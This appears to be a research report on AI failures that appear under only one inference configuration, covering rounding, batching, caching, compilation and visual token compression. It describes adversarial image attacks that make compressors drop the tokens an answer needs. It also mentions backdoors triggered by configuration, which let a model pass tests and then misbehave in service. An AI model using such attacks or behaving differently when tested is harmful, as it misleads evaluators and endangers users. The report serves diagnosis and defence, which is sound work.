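# Robustness failures that appear under only one inference configuration: why they are hard to diagnose and how to test for them

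## What an inference configuration is

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. During inference, software and hardware load the weights and use them to compute an answer from a user's input. Engineers can run the same weights in many ways, mostly to save time and money, and some failures occur in only one of those ways.

Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 2,000 dangerous requests, and the model refuses them all. After release, a few users report that it answered one. An engineer copies the prompt from the log, runs it on the test machine, gets a refusal and closes the ticket. The test machine and the live service have bit-for-bit identical weights. But the test machine ran one prompt at a time with no stored computation to reuse, while the live service processed the prompt alongside thirty others and reused computation stored from an earlier conversation.

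The inference configuration is everything besides the weights and the input that affects how an answer is computed: the software, the numerical precision, the hardware, and the settings for batching, caching, compression and sampling. A served configuration is one that answers real users' requests, and a service may have many. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a service that runs Claude models on three chip families, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, each with its own optimisations.

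The main piece of software is the inference engine, which runs a trained model and returns its output. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) counted 200 engines as of January 2026; vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp are among the widely used ones. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages of an engine's work. Before the engine handles requests, a conversion step may change the model's file format, store its weights at lower precision or split it across chips. When a request comes in, the engine parses the prompt and settings, schedules the request among those of other users, splits the text into tokens, generates new tokens one by one and turns them back into text. Two configurations can differ at any of these stages.

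### From scores to words

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it reads all the tokens so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If token i has logit z_i and the temperature setting is T, its probability is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens in the vocabulary. At temperature 1 with only three candidates, logits of 2.0, 1.9 and 0 become probabilities of about 49%, 44% and 7%.

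The engine then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, and engineers select it by setting the temperature to zero. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so in the example the second token would come up 44% of the time. Many services trim the list before drawing. Anthropic uses top-p sampling, which considers only the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. Engines also have their own default settings. Pape and colleagues found that Ollama, another popular engine, penalizes repeated tokens unless the user turns the penalty off.

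The same prompt can produce different text even under greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that greedy output changed with the type of graphics processor (GPU), the number of GPUs and the number of prompts processed together. These differences come from how computers add numbers.

### Rounding in one sum

Computers hold most of a model's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent for the scale. A common format for running models is bf16, which uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the significant digits. One more leading digit is implicit, so NVIDIA's *__nv_bfloat16* gives the total precision as 8 bits. This is about three decimal digits, as Nick Higham notes in *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?*. The gaps between neighbouring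 numbers widen as the numbers grow. Between 256 and 512, bf16 can hold only even whole numbers.

Now add 256, 1 and 1, rounding to bf16 after each step.

- (256 + 1) + 1. The first step should give 257, which bf16 cannot hold. It lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last binary digit is zero, here 256. The second 1 disappears in the same way. The total is 256.
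- 256 + (1 + 1). The first step gives 2 exactly. Adding 2 to 256 gives 258, which bf16 can hold. The total is 258.

Floating-point addition is not associative, which means that, unlike in exact arithmetic, moving the brackets in a sum can change the result. Higham gives a more drastic example of rounding error. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but a bf16 running total stops at 5.0625 after 65 terms because every later term is too small to change it. In the 32-bit format fp32, the total keeps growing for 2,097,152 terms.

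Real systems lose less accuracy than these sums suggest. PyTorch, a library that much AI software uses, typically keeps the running totals in 32 bits when it multiplies 16-bit matrices. This shrinks the error without removing it. The result is usually rounded back to 16 bits afterwards, and 32-bit totals also lose small additions once they grow large enough. Fp32 holds 24 significant bits, so (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 gives 16,777,216 instead of 16,777,218. PyTorch's reference page *Numerical accuracy* (2021) warns that the order of operations affects results, and that mathematically identical computations may not match bit for bit. Since a model performs billions of additions for each token, adding the same numbers in two different orders will rarely give results that agree in every digit.

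Most of these differences have no effect that a user would notice. But when two candidate tokens have almost the same score, a difference can change which one the model picks, and that can change the rest of the answer.

### What each optimisation saves and what it changes

Quantization means storing a model's numbers, or computing with them, using fewer bits. Seven billion weights take about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, so a quantized model fits on cheaper hardware and moves less data to and from memory. Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest value the smaller format can hold. The stored weights therefore differ slightly from the trained ones, but the training is the same, so precision counts as part of the configuration.

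Batching means processing several users' requests together on the same hardware. The chip fetches the weights from memory once for the whole group, so each request takes far less hardware time. But the low-level routines, called kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. A user who sends the same prompt twice may therefore get two different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to server load, which determines the batch size and which users can't see or control.

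Prefix caching reuses stored computation for the opening part of a prompt that the engine has processed before. This saves a lot of computation in chat services, which put the same long instructions in front of every conversation. It can also change a model's outputs, because computing a prompt in chunks changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. According to vLLM's documentation page *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the technique is "almost a free lunch and won't change model outputs", but that is guaranteed only in exact arithmetic. Pape and colleagues switched prefix caching off in several engines, four of which have it on by default, and the effect on scores ranged from negligible to several percentage points. With caching off, one small reasoning model in Ollama gained 3.54 points of accuracy on a science test, a net gain of seven correct answers out of 198.

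Compilation translates the model's program into instructions for a particular chip. The compiler makes the program faster by merging steps that would otherwise each access memory separately. In doing so, it may use a different algorithm for multiplying matrices or omit a conversion between 32 and 16 bits. GitCode's *Explanation of Automatic Fusion Module Precision Consistency* quotes Edward Yang, a core developer of PyTorch, who wrote in 2024 that PyTorch's compiler "does not guarantee exact bitwise equivalence" with uncompiled code.

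Approximate selection of likely tokens speeds up the last step. An engine that samples from the k most probable tokens has to find them among many thousands, and an exact search takes time. A faster method divides the scores into buckets, keeps the highest score in each and sorts only those. It misses a token that shares a bucket with a more probable one. JAX, a library for numerical computing, offers such a routine with a default target of finding 95% of the true top k on average. The most probable token should never be missed, since it has the highest score in any bucket. Anthropic adopted approximate selection on the understanding that any inaccuracy should therefore affect the least likely tokens, where it does little harm.

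Visual token compression applies to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These models cut an image into patches and turn each patch into a visual token. In *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a model that turns a 128-frame video into more than 18,000 visual tokens, and they put the visual share of a typical input at around 80%. Compression discards or merges most of the visual tokens. One common method scores each token by how much attention it receives from the words of the question and keeps only the highest-scoring fraction.

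The computation needed for attention, the operation in which tokens draw on one another, grows with the square of the input's length. If 80 of every 100 tokens are visual and the compressor keeps a quarter of those, 40 tokens remain, and attention needs 16% of the original computation. Compression is a much bigger change than rounding because it removes part of the picture, and the later layers of the model have to process the input without it. Zhang and colleagues point out that some systems automatically keep a smaller fraction of the visual tokens when load is high, so the configuration a user gets can depend on the time of day.

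### What counts as a configuration-specific failure

Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps answering correctly when something that should not matter changes. Researchers usually change the input. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, add faint random noise to an image and define the "robustness gap" as the difference in performance between clean and noisy images. This report considers changes to the configuration, alone or together with the input. Zhang and colleagues call vulnerabilities "state-specific" when the failures appear with compression on and disappear with it off.

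Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still There, No Longer Seen*, give a stricter definition for compressed images. They start with questions that the model answers correctly about the original image, both with all visual tokens and with a reduced number K. An attacker then alters the image slightly. The altered image counts as a compression-specific failure if the model still answers correctly with all tokens but wrongly with K. The starting condition excludes questions that the model already got wrong because of compression before the attack.

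The same idea extends to any two configurations, with or without an attacker. One is the reference configuration, usually the one with fewer optimisations, and the other is the served configuration, which is compared against it. For an input x, let R(x) be 1 if the model's answer in the reference configuration is acceptable and 0 otherwise, and let S(x) be the same for the served configuration. A configuration-specific failure is an input for which R(x) = 1 and S(x) = 0 with the same trained weights. "Acceptable" can mean a correct answer to a sum or a refusal of a dangerous request, as long as the same rule applies to both configurations. If the engine samples at random, single runs of the two configurations may differ by chance, so R and S have to be rates over repeated runs.

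The reference configuration need not be the better one. Pape and colleagues used the Hugging Face transformers library as their reference, but on the 198-question science test, the model Qwen3 4B answered six more questions correctly in llama.cpp (38.89%) than in transformers (35.86%). The reference provides a second result for the same input, without which nobody can tell a configuration-specific failure from an ordinary mistake.

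A failure that occurs in every configuration is outside the scope of this report. If the engineer's test machine had also answered the dangerous request, the company would have a serious safety problem, but one that an ordinary test would reveal. The distinction also matters for attacks on images. Li and colleagues ran an existing attack, VEAttack, against the model LLaVA on questions about which objects a picture contains. The attack succeeded 38.65% of the time even when the model kept every visual token, so compression could not have caused those errors.

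### Three origins

Some configuration-specific failures are accidents, such as a programmer's mistake in a kernel or a compiler mishandling one batch size. Real services, including Anthropic's, have had such failures. Liu and colleagues examined 929 bugs in five engines and found that over 35% had symptoms other than a crash, such as wrong output, a hang or slow running. Wrong output is easy to miss because the engine keeps returning text. Rounding can also cause a failure when every component works as designed, by changing a sum just enough to reverse a close decision.

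Other failures begin with an attacker who changes the pixels of a normal image too slightly for a person to notice, so that the compressor ranks the important patches low and discards them. With compression off, the model receives those patches and answers correctly. Such an attacker may need little access. The method of Li and colleagues uses the model's image encoder, but not the language model, the compressor or the number of tokens kept.

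The remaining origin is the model itself, when someone alters the weights before release so that the model behaves well in one configuration and badly in another. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger, which here is the inference configuration rather than a phrase in the prompt. Pape and colleagues cite recent security studies that use numerical differences between platforms and kernels to activate backdoors in language and vision-language models.

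From outside, all three can look like the invented case, with a bad answer in service and a good one on the test machine, but they need different remedies. Patching the software fixes a bug, and the same weights then work correctly. A crafted image calls for a more robust compressor, or none, and an evaluator who tests only ordinary images may never see the problem. If the weights have been altered, changing the configuration removes the symptom but leaves the backdoor in the file, where it can still affect anyone who runs the model in the configuration that triggers it.

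## How rounding differences change a model's answer

Rounding can change a model's answer when two tokens have almost the same logit. In bf16, a difference of a few thousandths is sometimes enough.

### From a tiny difference to a different token

Suppose that in exact arithmetic, a model would give token A a logit of 12.51 and token B a logit of 12.53. Greedy decoding should pick B. But between 8 and 16, bf16 can hold only multiples of 0.0625, so the nearest available values are 12.5 and 12.5625. Both logits round to 12.5. If the decoder breaks ties by picking the token that comes first in the vocabulary, and A comes before B, the model outputs A.

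Now suppose another configuration adds in a different order, which makes B's logit 0.002 higher, at 12.532, before the final rounding. That is above 12.53125, the halfway point between 12.5 and 12.5625, so it rounds up to 12.5625. B now leads by 0.0625, and the model outputs B.

A near-tie is a point where the two highest-scoring tokens are so close that rounding can decide which one ranks first. If rounding can move any logit by at most e, in the worst case the leading token's logit falls by e and the runner-up's rises by e. Rounding therefore cannot change the order when the lead is more than 2e.

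Yuan and colleagues report an example in which a model answered the same question twice in bf16. The two answers were identical until one continued with "know" and the other with "have". In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, a lead of about 0.125 in logits. In the second, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the top two tokens have to be for batching to change which token ranks first. They ran text through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, first one sequence at a time and then in batches of 32, using fp16, a 16-bit format with three more significant bits than bf16. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), and at all 62 its lead over the second token had been under 0.05. Only 4.3% of positions had a lead that small, and the top token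 changed at fewer than one in twenty of them. Nothing changed when they ran the sequences alone a second time, so batching was the cause.

In a separate comparison of formats on the same model, the top token changed at 320 positions in bf16, 45 in fp16 and none in fp32. In bf16, the lead stayed the same about half the time, because the error was too small to reach the next value bf16 can hold. When the lead did change, it changed by at least 0.0625, the same step as in the example above.

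Larger models behave similarly. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested five models with 1 to 14 billion weights on maths and coding problems in bf16. Batching changed the token at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps. In four of the models, the two competing tokens were always among the top three. The fifth was a 7-billion-weight model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In about 10% of its changes, one of the two tokens ranked below the top 50 in the other run, which a near-tie does not easily explain.

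### From one token to a different text

Once two runs differ by one token, the model is continuing from different text, and much larger differences can follow. In September 2025 Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", both of which are correct. Most of the 80 different answers came from later splits among the 992.

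Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 chat requests one at a time and then again on a busy server, with 512 tokens per answer. The first few hundred tokens typically matched, but in most answers the second mismatch came almost immediately after the first. This measure overstates how much the texts differ, because it compares them position by position and one extra word shifts everything after it.

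Yuan and colleagues write that rounding error builds up as an answer gets longer, but Chu and colleagues found a different pattern. They compared the intermediate results that the engine stores for each token in a batched run and a reproducible one. The difference stayed flat until the first changed token, then jumped by a factor of at least 12 in all five models. This suggests that long answers diverge more often mainly because they contain more near-ties. If each token has a 0.5% chance of changing, independently of the others, a 500-token answer has only an 8% chance of staying unchanged. This estimate is crude, because some texts contain more near-ties than others, but it is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' results for a reasoning model on a set of maths problems. Across 12 configurations, over 90% of the model's answers diverged somewhere in bf16, compared with 2.2% in fp32.

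If near-ties are the cause, a model with fewer of them should diverge less. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested this by fine-tuning a small model with a penalty on small leads. The share of answers that differed between single and batched runs was 38.1%, compared with 53.8% for the same model fine-tuned without the penalty. The penalty also lowered accuracy from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining changes happened at the same small leads as before, with a median of 0.125, because training had made near-ties rarer without changing the rounding.

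### Why other users' requests can change the result

On a live service, a model's answers can vary even at temperature zero because the set of requests the engine receives keeps changing. An engine that receives exactly the same set of requests repeats its results. The variation is commonly blamed on the GPU running thousands of operations at once, which finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines showed that this is not the cause in ordinary language model inference. Multiplying the same two bf16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits every time.

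*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect of batch size with a small example. A GPU is fastest when all its processing units are busy. Suppose it has two units and has to add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for one request.

- If the request is alone, the kernel splits the sum so that both units have something to do. One computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the kernel then adds the two results. The order is (a + b) + (c + d).
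- If there are four requests, both units are busy without any splitting. Each takes two whole requests and adds their numbers from left to right. The order is ((a + b) + c) + d.

Take 256, 1, 1 and 1, and round to bf16 after every step. The request on its own gets 256 + 2 = 258. In the batch of four it gets 256, because each 1 disappears as it is added. The exact total is 259. The other requests' numbers never entered the sum, and only the number of requests made a difference. (Real kernels mostly keep 32-bit running totals, so the actual differences are much smaller.)

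*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that engines select kernels and their settings partly by the number of tokens in the batch, and that two kernels that compute the same sum can round it differently. Scheduling can also affect rounding. If the engine processes 100 tokens together and the next 50 one at a time, attention groups its sums differently than if it had processed all 150 together.

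The effect does not grow steadily with batch size. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran sequences of 384 tokens in bf16, batches of 8 and 16 changed the lead at more than half of the positions, while batches of 32 changed it at none. With sequences of 512 tokens, no batch size they tried changed the lead. An engineer who tested only that length would conclude that the model's output does not depend on batch size.

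### How batch-invariant kernels prevent it

A batch-invariant kernel computes the same result for a request regardless of the other requests in the batch. It adds each request's numbers in the same order at every batch size, even when another order would be faster. In the example above, it could always compute (a + b) + (c + d), even in the batch of four, where splitting the sum only adds work.

Thinking Machines wrote batch-invariant versions of the three operations in a language model that involve long sums.

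- **Normalisation** rescales the numbers that represent a token. The kernel keeps each token's sum on a single processing unit, so some units sit idle when the batch is small.
- **Matrix multiplication** normally uses different block sizes for different batches, and sometimes splits sums when the batch is small. The new kernel uses one layout for everything, which cost about 20% of the speed of NVIDIA's standard library.
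- **Attention** sums over all the earlier tokens. In a long conversation one unit would take too long, so the kernel has to split the sum. Standard kernels choose the number of pieces according to how much work the chip already has. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

Attention also has to give the same result whether or not some tokens come from a cache. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 and handles cached and new tokens separately. It needs three blocks for 80 cached tokens and two for 48 new ones, but only four blocks if it processes all 128 together, and this different grouping can change the rounding. Thinking Machines solved this by putting all the tokens in one sequence before dividing it into blocks. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

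A batch-invariant kernel can make answers identical without making them better. It still rounds, and its rounding may lead the model to choose the worse of two nearly tied tokens every time. It also guarantees identical answers only within one fixed setup. Zhao and colleagues note that, with their own method, a change of hardware, kernel version, number format or number of GPUs can still change the arithmetic.

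The main obstacle to reproducible output is speed. In Thinking Machines' test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard engine and 42 seconds with the best batch-invariant version. Gond and colleagues measured SGLang generating 931 tokens per second for eleven ordinary requests. When one of the eleven needed reproducible output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415. In November 2026, Xin and colleagues found that the built-in reproducible modes took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as standard settings in SGLang, and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM.

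Several groups have found methods with less overhead. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels that are already batch-invariant and fix the values that the engine uses to select among them, which brings the average time per token to about 1.1 times the standard. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and then pad every batch to the same size with dummy entries, so ordinary kernels always add in the same order. Gond and colleagues let the engine generate text at full speed, recompute it in batches of a fixed size, and go back to the last matching token if the two disagree. Chu and colleagues recompute a token only when its lead over the next candidate is small. This made every answer reproducible. It required rechecking 19% of steps in one model and 15% in another, but about half in the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Checking only the small leads was enough, which is further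 evidence that the changes start at near-ties.

New kernels can bring the problem back. AI agents now write GPU kernels, and their developers usually test them for speed and for agreement with a reference within a small tolerance. A kernel can pass such a test at every batch size and still give results that differ slightly between batch sizes. In *God Does Not Play Dice*, Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) examined 83 published AI-written kernels for which batching was relevant and found that 19 were not batch-invariant. One of the 19 used the batch size to calculate how many pieces to split a sum into.

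### Compiled models and three kinds of equivalence

Compilers also reorder arithmetic before the model receives any requests. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A model computes 0.1x + 0.3, subtracts 0.1 and divides by the square root of 1. The compiler merges these steps into 0.1x + 0.2. The two calculations are mathematically equal, but the computer rounds at different points.

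Chen and colleagues distinguish three senses in which the compiled model can still be the same model as the original. Let M(x) be the list of scores the original model gives to the possible labels for an input x, and let C(x) be the list from the compiled version.

- **Semantic equivalence:** the scores are exactly the same on every possible input, so M(x) = C(x) for all x.
- **Decision equivalence:** the top-scoring label is the same on every possible input, though the scores may differ. In symbols, argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) for all x.
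- **Observable decision equivalence:** the top-scoring label is the same on every input in a finite sample, which testers usually draw at random.

Ordinary testing can establish only observable decision equivalence, since nobody can run every possible input.

Chen and colleagues first tested three image classifiers with three compilers, on both a CPU and a GPU, using 100 random test images for each of the 18 combinations. In every combination, at least some of the compiled model's scores differed from the original's, though by less than a millionth. None of the compiled models was therefore semantically equivalent to its original, but each gave every image the same label as the original did.

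They then took 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and compiled them with PyTorch's compiler. This time they started from ordinary photographs rather than random images. They adjusted the pixels step by step to shrink the gap between the model's two highest scores, then checked whether the original and compiled versions gave different labels. When the labels differed, they replaced less important pixels with random values, keeping only those needed to change the label in at least 80% of trials. They succeeded for 31 of the 100 models.

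The two experiments used different models, but both results could hold for a single model. Suppose the top label's lead is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and compilation can shift it by a millionth. Then only one random image in ten million is close enough to a tie for compilation to change its label, and a sample of 100 has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing one. The search looks for exactly those images. Its success disproves decision equivalence for the 31 models, while the perfect agreement on random images shows only that such inputs are rare. The 31% figure doesn't measure how often compilation would mislabel a user's photograph, because the search constructed its images to make the label change. For the other 69 models, the search may have missed an input that exists.

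Chen and colleagues also showed that someone who deliberately alters a model before release can make compilation change its behaviour far more reliably.

### Most answers do not change

On most inputs, the leading tokens are not close to tied at the point that decides the answer, and many token changes affect only the wording. Xin and colleagues ran two models on 1,319 school maths problems in SGLang with standard settings, at three levels of load. The text changed on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 for Llama-3.1-70B, but the final answer changed on only 33 (2.5%) and 16 (1.2%), respectively. Overall accuracy moved by no more than 0.3 percentage points, so comparing total scores would barely have revealed the changed answers.

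Rounding can affect accuracy more on harder problems. Yuan and colleagues gave 30 problems from a mathematics competition to a reasoning model in bf16, under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy across these combinations was 9 percentage points, or about three problems. In fp32, the standard deviation was zero. The model writes very long solutions, so there are many points where a near-tie between tokens can occur.

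A near-tie at the start of a reply can also decide whether the model refuses a dangerous request or answers it, but a model that strongly favours refusing is unlikely to comply because of a rounding difference. An engineer can check this by finding the first token where the two configurations' outputs differ and checking its lead in the reference configuration. If the lead is several logit units, rounding is an unlikely cause. A more likely cause is something that moves the logits much further, such as a bug, a different default setting or an optimisation that discards part of the input.

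## How discarding image tokens creates failures of its own

Visual token compression is the best-documented source of configuration-specific failures that are too large for rounding to explain. Several groups have run the same images through the same model with and without compression. In some experiments, compression made more than half of the correct answers wrong.

### How a compressor chooses what to keep

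Most compressors score every visual token and keep the k tokens with the highest scores. The version of LLaVA that Li and colleagues tested turns an image into 576 visual tokens, so a retention rate of 20% leaves 116.

The score usually comes from attention. FastV, one of the most studied compressors, measures how strongly the last token of the prompt attends to each visual token at the second layer of the language model. By then the last token has drawn on the rest of the question, so a high score suggests the visual token matters for the answer. PyramidDrop does the same at several layers and keeps fewer tokens each time. SparseVLM bases its scores on several words of the question.

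VisionZip selects tokens earlier, at the output of the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns the image into tokens. It ranks tokens by attention within the encoder, so it selects the same ones whatever the user asks. Other methods compress inside the encoder, which speeds up the encoder too, but according to *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026), they risk discarding tokens that the language model would have needed.

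Suppose a user asks whether a traffic light is red, and the compressor keeps the three highest-scoring of six image tokens. The scores are 0.30, 0.22, 0.16, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.07. The traffic light's token scores 0.16 and a patch of wall scores 0.15, so the compressor keeps the light. If a little noise in the image swaps those two scores, it keeps the wall and discards the light.

- **Without compression**, the light gets slightly less attention at one layer. All six tokens are still there, and every later layer computes attention again from scratch.
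- **With compression**, the light drops to fourth place and the compressor removes it. Later layers cannot attend to a token that no longer exists.

Zhang and colleagues observed this difference in images they had altered to disturb the ranking. At the second layer, tokens that had been among the 100 least important moved into the top 100. Later layers shifted attention back to the informative tokens when the model ran without compression, but compression had already removed those tokens and kept the uninformative ones. If a compressor works at several layers, each stage can choose only from the tokens the previous stage kept, so later stages cannot recover a token that was discarded by mistake.

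### Changed answers on ordinary images

Compression changes some answers even when nobody has tampered with the image. *Does Acceleration Cause Hidden Instability in Vision Language Models?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without several speed-ups on ten benchmarks. These are its averages for five compressors on LLaVA-1.5.

| Compressor | Drop in score (points) | Answers changed | Changed from right to wrong |
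|---|---|---|---|
| FastV | 0.69 | 7.00% | 2.14% |
| PyramidDrop | 0.54 | 9.91% | 2.87% |
| SparseVLM | 0.78 | 12.22% | 3.59% |
| VisionZip | 0.76 | 13.80% | 4.07% |
| HiRED | 0.56 | 18.23% | 5.29% |

The drop in score is a poor guide to how many answers changed. HiRED had the second-smallest drop but changed the most answers. On a test of reading text in photographs, HiRED raised LLaVA's score by 2.5 points while turning 7.4% of the answers from right to wrong. Sun and colleagues also tested blurred and noisy images and misspelt questions, and the compressed and original models disagreed more often on these.

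### Random noise and the clean ranking

Zhang and colleagues used random noise, which isn't aimed at any target, to look for the cause. They changed each colour value in an image by at most 16 or 32 levels out of 255 and tested LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. They varied the share of image tokens kept from 100% to 10%. Noise lowered both models' accuracy more with compression than without, and the drop grew as the compressor kept fewer tokens. At 20% retention, the stronger noise lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 97.75% to 95.50% without compression, and from 88.42% to 79.10% with FastV.

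Noise could lower accuracy by damaging the content of the tokens that the compressor keeps, or by making the compressor keep the wrong ones. One experiment separated these effects by giving the model the noisy image but forcing the compressor to use the ranking from the clean image. Accuracy returned almost to the clean level, so the noisy tokens were still good enough to answer from, and most of the damage came from the changed ranking. This method can diagnose the failure but can't prevent it in a live service, which has no clean copy of a user's noisy image.

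### Exchanging tokens in images that already fail

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on attacked images. They used VEAttack, which was not designed with compression in mind, to alter images until LLaVA answered correctly with all its tokens but wrongly with VisionZip. They then swapped a few kept tokens for discarded ones, without changing the altered image or the number of tokens. With a budget of 64 tokens, VisionZip keeps 54 individually and merges the rest into 10. In the main comparison, they swapped 7.5% of the individually kept tokens, which is four at this budget.

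A guided exchange restored the discarded tokens that most supported the correct answer and removed the kept tokens that supported it least. The model then answered correctly in 42.0% of cases, compared with 17.4% when the same number of tokens was exchanged at random. Since the image and the token count were the same in both, the difference must come from which tokens the model received.

Both halves of the exchange helped. Restoring useful tokens in place of random ones gave 33.4%, and removing unhelpful tokens to make room for random ones gave 28.0%.

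The guided exchange needs the correct answer to choose its tokens, so no service could use it. It also left 58% of the failures in place. Larger exchanges repaired more. If a failure counts as repaired when any exchange of up to 15% fixes it, guided exchanges repaired 53.4% of failures and random ones repaired 31.0%. Some of the remaining failures may need still more tokens restored, and in others the attack may have damaged the tokens themselves. Restored tokens tended to help more when the attack had changed their content less, but this is only a correlation and was not consistent across budgets.

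### The compression sensitivity gap

Zhang and colleagues next built an attack that aims to disturb the ranking while leaving the uncompressed model's answers intact. They measure its success by the compression sensitivity gap, which compares two ratios:

gap = (attacked accuracy ÷ clean accuracy, without compression) − (attacked accuracy ÷ clean accuracy, with compression)

For LLaVA on POPE, with FastV keeping 20% of the tokens, the accuracies were as follows.

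| | Clean images | Attacked images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without compression | 0.9775 | 0.9196 | 0.9408 |
| With compression | 0.8842 | 0.3633 | 0.4109 |

The gap is 0.9408 − 0.4109 = 0.5299, or about 53%. Dividing by the clean accuracy in each configuration avoids attributing to the attack the accuracy that compression loses on clean images. The gap was 0.29 when FastV kept half of the tokens and 0.77 when it kept a tenth.

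Across 27 combinations of three models, three benchmarks and three compressors, the average gap was 47.61% for the attack and 2.36% for random noise of the same maximum strength. Noise disturbs the ranking in no particular direction, so the compressor often still keeps the important tokens. Under attack, the uncompressed model kept 92% of its clean accuracy on average, so some of the failures remain when compression is off.

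An accuracy of 36% on yes-or-no questions is worse than guessing, which should give about 50%. This is probably because the test includes only questions for which removing the image changed the model's answer. If the model answers such a question correctly with the image, its answer without the image must be wrong. A model that loses the relevant part of the image and falls back on its default answer will therefore usually be wrong. Selecting questions this way ensures that the test measures vision, but it also raises the failure rate above what it would be on a normal mix of questions.

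### The compression-specific failure rate

Four accuracies cannot show which questions failed. If compression makes ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct, accuracy stays the same. Li and colleagues therefore count individual questions. Their compression-specific failure rate is the number of failures that meet their strict definition, divided by the number of questions the model answers correctly both with and without compression before the attack.

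Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly in both configurations. After an attack, it gets 50 of the 800 wrong even with all tokens, and another 160 wrong only under compression. The failure rate is 160 ÷ 800 = 20%. It excludes the 50 because the model gets them wrong even without compression.

Their own attack caused an average failure rate of 20.35% on LLaVA across three benchmarks, four compressors and four token budgets. It also made 6.92% of the correct answers wrong when compression was off. The failure rate rose from 12.04% to 28.78% as the token budget fell from 192 to 32. Among the compressors, PruMerge, which merges similar tokens, had the highest failure rate, at 31.96%.

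### Why the same attack scores so differently

Li and colleagues also ran the earlier attack by Zhang and colleagues on LLaVA, and it averaged only 3.24%. In the original experiments, its average gap on LLaVA was about 50%.

The stricter criterion does not explain this. In the example above, accuracy on attacked images was 91.96% without compression and 36.33% with it, so at least 55.63% of the questions were right without compression and wrong with it. Before the attack, at most 11.58% were wrong with compression and at most 2.25% were wrong without it. Subtracting both leaves at least 41.8% of all questions. That is at least 47% of those the model had answered correctly both ways, so the attack would have scored at least 47% under the paired criterion too.

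The choice of compressor only partly explains the earlier attack's lower scores. The attack targets a question-based ranking of tokens at a known layer. VisionZip and the similar VisPruner instead rank tokens by attention in the vision encoder, and PruMerge also merges them, so lower scores on those three are unsurprising. But the attack did no better on FastV, the compressor that the original work mainly tested it on.

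| LLaVA with FastV | Earlier attack | Li and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| POPE | 3.28% | 16.55% |
| TextVQA | 2.85% | 19.96% |
| MME | 2.98% | 12.23% |

These are averages over four budgets. The 128-token budget is 22% of the total, close to the 20% in the worked example, and the earlier attack still scored only 2.90% on POPE at that budget.

The earlier attack scored low even though it uses the whole model, the user's question and the details of the compressor. Li and colleagues' attack did better with only the vision encoder and a range of possible budgets, reusing one altered image for every compressor. This matters in practice because many products use a public vision encoder, while an outsider rarely knows the compressor's settings.

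Two other differences are more likely causes. The original experiments allowed each colour value to change by up to 32 levels, and the rerun allowed only 4. Zhang and colleagues found that their attack grew stronger with a larger limit, but they tried no limit below 16. The rerun also used a random sample of questions instead of only those that depend on the image, and neither group tested how much this choice matters. The contribution of each difference is therefore unknown.

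*Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a third measurement. The earlier attack scored 15.7% when allowed a change of only 2 levels.

| Earlier attack on LLaVA | Zhang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to a colour value | 32 of 255 | 4 of 255 | 2 of 255 |
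| Questions | Only those that need the image | Random sample | Only those that need the image |
| Compressors | FastV, PyramidDrop, SparseVLM | FastV, VisionZip, VisPruner, PruMerge | FlowCut, VisionZip, VisPruner, PruMerge |
| Measure | Gap between accuracy ratios | Paired failure rate | Paired failure rate, slightly different base |
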